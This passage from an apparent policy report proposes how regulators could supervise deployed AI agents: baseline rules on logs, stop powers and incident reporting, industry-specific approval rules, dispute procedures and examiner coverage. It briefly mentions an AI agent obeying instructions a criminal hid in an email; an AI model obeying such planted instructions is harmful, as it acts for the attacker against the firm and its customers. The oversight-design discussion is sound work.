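In a mixed design, a general body would set a baseline for all agents, covering identity, logs, the power to stop an agent and incident reports. Industry bodies would decide which actions need approval and how many agents one person can supervise, since these differ by industry.

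The table applies this design to the three firms. The approval rules are invented.

| | Brokerage | Hospital | Online clothes shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets approval rules and examines the firm | FINRA | The hospital's accreditor | The general body |
| What a person must approve | An order far larger than the customer's usual trades | Any drug order outside the patient's treatment plan | A refund above $500, or a second refund for one purchase |
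| How to stop the agent safely | Cancel open orders and block new ones | Hand its tasks to a named nurse or pharmacist | Pause all refunds |

All three firms would report the repeated actions to the general body in the same format. The general body could then trace the fault to the update and tell the industry bodies, which would decide how their firms should respond.

The federal government has already drafted some of what a baseline would need. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, recommends ten voluntary practices. They include monitoring agents, securing the monitors, keeping evidence, shutting down unwanted activity and notifying the government. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test powerful agents, but they "may also apply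 to deployers".

The document's definition of an incident is too narrow for a minimum standard of supervision. It covers significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or controls. It excludes attacks, such as when a criminal hides instructions in an email and the agent obeys them, and it is unclear whether an accidental double refund would count. A supervision body would want reports of both, and of any period when a required supervisor was absent or the activity feed was down. It could keep the document's separate category for near misses, which would reveal weak supervision before anyone lost money.

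The approval rule should depend on the action as well as the firm. If a brokerage's agent trades shares, FINRA's rule would apply, but if it books a flight, the general body's default rule for purchases would apply. If the rule depended only on the firm, a company could put its riskiest agents in whichever of its businesses had the most lenient regulator.

Industry bodies might still set low standards to please their members, as the NASD tolerated the pricing habits of Nasdaq dealers. The general body could reveal this by planting similar test errors in every industry and publishing how many each industry's supervisors caught.

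#### Who would settle conflicts

An industry body could add to the baseline but not weaken it. That would settle most conflicts, but the general body might still order every firm to stop a faulty agent within a minute when a hospital needs ten minutes to hand over its patients safely. The statute could give the general body's supervising agency the final decision on whether agents must stop, and the industry's agency the final decision on how to stop them safely.

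Agencies will sometimes disagree about which of them is responsible. In 2010, Congress created a procedure for settling such disputes over new financial products that could fall under either the SEC or the futures regulator. Either agency can ask the other for a decision within 120 days, and an appeals court can settle the dispute. A similar procedure would suit AI agents. Without one, the White House could impose an answer, since the president can now fire the leaders of most agencies, but the next president might change it.

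A firm with several regulators should not have the same logs examined several times. When a broker belongs to more than one SRO, the SEC can designate one of them to examine the broker's finances. A supermarket chain that also runs pharmacies and a bank could likewise have one lead examiner for its agents, and that examiner would share the results with the other regulators.

#### Firms with no regulator

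Congress has before assigned one agency the firms that no other regulator covers. Under a 1999 law on protecting customers' financial data, bank regulators, the SEC and state insurance regulators each cover the firms they already regulate. The Federal Trade Commission covers the remaining financial companies, such as mortgage brokers and many car dealers that arrange loans.

The Commission does not routinely examine those companies, so it depends heavily on complaints and reports of breaches. This would be a serious weakness for agents, because poor supervision produces few complaints. The general body would need its own examiners, though fewer than if it worked alone. Suppose 5,000 deployers had to register and industry bodies already examined 3,000 of them. If the general body examined each of the others every three years, it would do about 670 examinations a year, compared with about 1,670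 if it had to cover all 5,000.

Many shops would be too small to register, and few build their own agents. A company that rents out agents to thousands of small shops could register in their place. It would keep the logs, provide a way to stop the agents and employ supervisors for the shops to share.
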